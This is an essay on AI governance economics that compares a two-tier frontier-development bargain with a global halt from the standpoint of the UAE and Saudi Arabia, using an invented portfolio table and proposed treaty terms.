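A two-tier bargain and a halt for everyone would both stop a Gulf state from training a frontier model, but they would affect its other interests very differently. Under a two-tier bargain, a few permitted companies keep developing frontier models, and everyone else gives up trying in return for access. The permitted companies would face no new competitors, so their shares could rise, and they would still need data centres. Under a halt, the developers' share prices and their demand for new machines would probably fall, so even a state that had never wanted its own model would lose as an investor and as a host.

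The table shows this for an invented state. The values, in billions of dollars, are assumptions, not estimates for the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The last item is what the government would pay to keep the right to develop a frontier model.

| Item | No agreement | Two-tier bargain | Halt, state joins | Halt, state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in American developers | 40 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Data centres in operation | 20 | 22 | 16 | 5 |
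| Expected profit on planned data centres | 20 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Right to its own frontier model | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 85 | 92 | 41 | 30 |

The halt costs this state $44 billion, of which its own frontier model accounts for only $5 billion. The two-tier bargain also takes away the state's right to its own frontier model, but leaves it $7 billion better off. The government would have reason to oppose that bargain only if it valued its own model at more than $12 billion.

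Refusing to join a halt would not protect the value of the state's shares in American companies, because those companies would have stopped anyway. The state would also lose its tenants and its supply of new chips. Once Washington and Beijing had agreed to stop, this government would do better to join unless it valued its own model at more than $16 billion. It might value the model that highly if it hoped to catch up while the leaders were stopped, but staying out would risk sanctions or sabotage. A government with this portfolio can protect itself better by lobbying Washington for a two-tier bargain before a halt is agreed.

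Different assumptions would reverse these results. If the permitted laboratories had to keep all their new machines in the United States, the state would lose its planned data centres, and the two-tier bargain would cost it $13 billion. Price controls on the laboratories could stop their shares from rising, and a state that held shares only in a company without a permit would lose money.

A halt could also do less damage than assumed in the table. If a limit on new chips made existing ones so scarce that working data centres doubled in value, and developers saved enough on training to keep their share prices up, the state would break even. In Khaleej Times' *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (2026), Matt Swalley of the storage company Vdura expects inference to make up 90% of AI work by 2030. If he is right, a ban on large training runs would leave most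 of the demand for data centres in place. But he sells storage for AI, and his forecast presumably assumes that models keep improving.

The table also leaves out the danger that a halt is supposed to prevent. Suppose the UAE's government values the country's survival at $2 trillion, which is less than four years of its economic output, and that a halt would remove the danger completely. The halt would be worth its $44 billion cost if the chance of a catastrophe without it were above about 2%. MIRI thinks the chance is far higher. Neither Gulf government seems to have published a view, and a ruler who thought the danger negligible would consider only the cost.

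American companies might also agree among themselves on something between these two designs. Khaleej Times reported in October that Sam Altman had suggested leading laboratories might be close to a pact to slow development. Dario Amodei wants them to slow down only as much as they can while staying ahead of China. MGX owns shares in three likely members of such a pact, and would probably lose less from a slowdown that kept them in the lead than from a halt. The pact would not bind MBZUAI or TII unless they joined.

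### What others could offer

The agreement proposed by the MIRI Technical Governance Team would give members access to the coalition's computing clusters, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Neither offer would benefit the UAE or Saudi Arabia much, because both are rich and are building their own clusters. The penalties for staying out would matter more. They include bans on importing AI services from non-members, which could damage the UAE's plan to export models. The team considers it vital that countries with very many advanced chips join, and proposes sanctions and visa bans if inducements fail. A Gulf state with more chips could therefore ask for better terms, but would also face more pressure to join.

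Any inducement from Washington has a weakness, because the United States would be both the supplier and one of the main countries writing the rules. The clearest example is guaranteed access to the leading models in place of a national frontier programme. Forethought suggests that middle powers obtain such guarantees by building secure data centres for AI companies, or by investing in the companies once they are publicly listed. It also says they should insist on the same commercial terms as American firms and comparable access for their armed forces. But a company can keep such a promise only while its government allows it. In June 2026, a US order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers overnight.

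Forethought suggests a drastic remedy for a later stage: allies could destroy data centres in the United States if Washington withdrew their access. Washington is unlikely to give that power to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, which both depend on its missile defences. It might accept keeping a copy of each permitted model in the Gulf under joint guard, if the host could run the copy but not retrain it. The copy would still work if Washington broke its promise, though it would gradually become outdated. The developers would object that someone might steal it.

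A guaranteed share of permitted hosting would replace some of the growth that a limit on new chips would prevent, though nobody seems to have proposed national quotas for hosting. A host should ask for early delivery of chips, because Washington could delay a delivery promised for 2029, which makes that promise worth much less than chips already in place. Other members would worry that early deliveries made breakout easier. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposal partly addresses this worry, as it would require a state that withdraws to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its clusters. This requirement would protect the other members but give the host less leverage if Washington broke its commitments.

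The Gulf could also offer itself as a place where inspectors monitor other countries' computing. No proposal gives it this role, but some conditions would suit it in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Every large cluster might have to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport so that inspectors can reach it, and they could ask a country to gather its chips at fewer sites. Abu Dhabi has the airports, but it is considering spreading its campus across many sites to protect it from Iran, which would make inspection harder.

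An inspected site would bring in rent and might replace some of the prestige of a national model. Washington would also find it somewhat harder to shut the site down alone if Chinese and other inspectors worked there, though it could still refuse to replace old chips. The host would be safer if it had a say in the rules. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It has a 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. Each member has one vote, and exceptions to the training limits need a two-thirds majority. The UAE or Saudi Arabia could win a seat on that council more easily than on the one in the MIRI draft described earlier, which would start with only the United States and China as members.

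Shared profits would compensate a state for lost rent and lower share prices. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the idea, but nobody seems to have worked out a formula for the Gulf. At a 5% return, it would take $2.2 billion a year to make up the $44 billion loss in the hypothetical portfolio. Laboratories permitted under a two-tier bargain might be able to pay that, but a halt would leave less profit to share when the Gulf most needed compensation. The laboratories could also shift or hide profits, and Washington could block the payments. Shares also give a claim on profits and are safer because the investor already owns them, although Washington can freeze them too.

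An equal-terms clause, like the one in the UAE's nuclear agreement, would reduce the incentive to hold out for a better deal. Nobody appears to have proposed one for chips or for a restraint agreement. The nuclear clause gives the UAE only a right to talks, but a stronger version would raise the UAE's chip allowance automatically whenever Washington raised another Gulf state's. Washington could still break its word, but this would be obvious if the allowances were public. The clause would also help Washington refuse special requests, since it would have to give the other states any concession it gave to one.

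### Terms for the UAE

The UAE resembles the invented state fairly closely, with valuable shares, some working data centres and much larger plans. It has good reason to prefer a two-tier bargain and to lobby against a halt. It could give up frontier training in return for promises of access from both the US government and the companies, local copies of the models, early chip deliveries and an automatic equal-terms clause. It would need a training ceiling of about 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁴, so that MBZUAI and TII could keep training at their present scale.

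The UAE would also value a visible role in making the agreement. It expects to host the AI summit in 2028, after Geneva in 2027, according to GCC Business News' *Saudi Arabia supports New Delhi AI Declaration; Drives Vision 2030*. If governments signed an agreement at the 2028 summit, Abu Dhabi would gain prestige that did not depend on the quality of its models.

The UAE's best reason to refuse is that it would need its own training teams if Washington withdrew the access it had promised. If the teams at MBZUAI and TII had broken up by then, the UAE could not quickly replace them. Its bargaining power could also shrink over a long agreement. Al Olama told the October meeting that governments were "not going to be at the mercy of a company", according to The National, and he would presumably say the same of a foreign government. The UAE could reduce this risk by keeping its teams working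 on models below the ceiling, but other members would then have to accept that it could return to larger models fairly quickly.

### Terms for Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia would gain much less than the UAE from higher share prices. Its best-known holding, Humain's stake in SpaceX, is fairly small, and only part of SpaceX's value comes from AI. Most of the gains it hopes for from hosting are still to come. A quota based on chips already installed would therefore suit the UAE and hurt Saudi Arabia, which should ask for one based on planned capacity or population. Shared profits of $2.2 billion a year would not be enough to persuade it, since they equal about 1% of its 2024 oil export earnings.

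Saudi Arabia would also want permission to adapt foreign models to Arabic. Raising the MIRI draft's limit on further training from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, for approved language work only, would probably have made humain-m3 legal. The kingdom's request for technology transfer at the UN is consistent with this, and Mistral or Cohere could provide some of the training without giving Saudi Arabia a frontier model. MIRI would probably object that inspectors could not easily tell language training from other improvements.

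Saudi Arabia's best reason to refuse an agreement is that it could make the UAE's lead permanent. Qatar also has a larger chip allowance than Saudi Arabia, so the kingdom might be accepting third place in its region before Humain had built most of its data centres. It held out against permanent limits on uranium enrichment and might do the same here.

Saudi Arabia would therefore be more likely to accept a temporary agreement, perhaps one lasting ten years with a review before renewal. The agreement could also state that Saudi Arabia's limits would lapse if the promised chips or access did not arrive. Saudi Arabia would then not need a court to enforce the US promise, because breaking it would end the limits the United States wanted. But a commercial dispute could also end the limits while the models were as dangerous as before, so states that wanted the agreement for safety would have reason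 to resist the clause.
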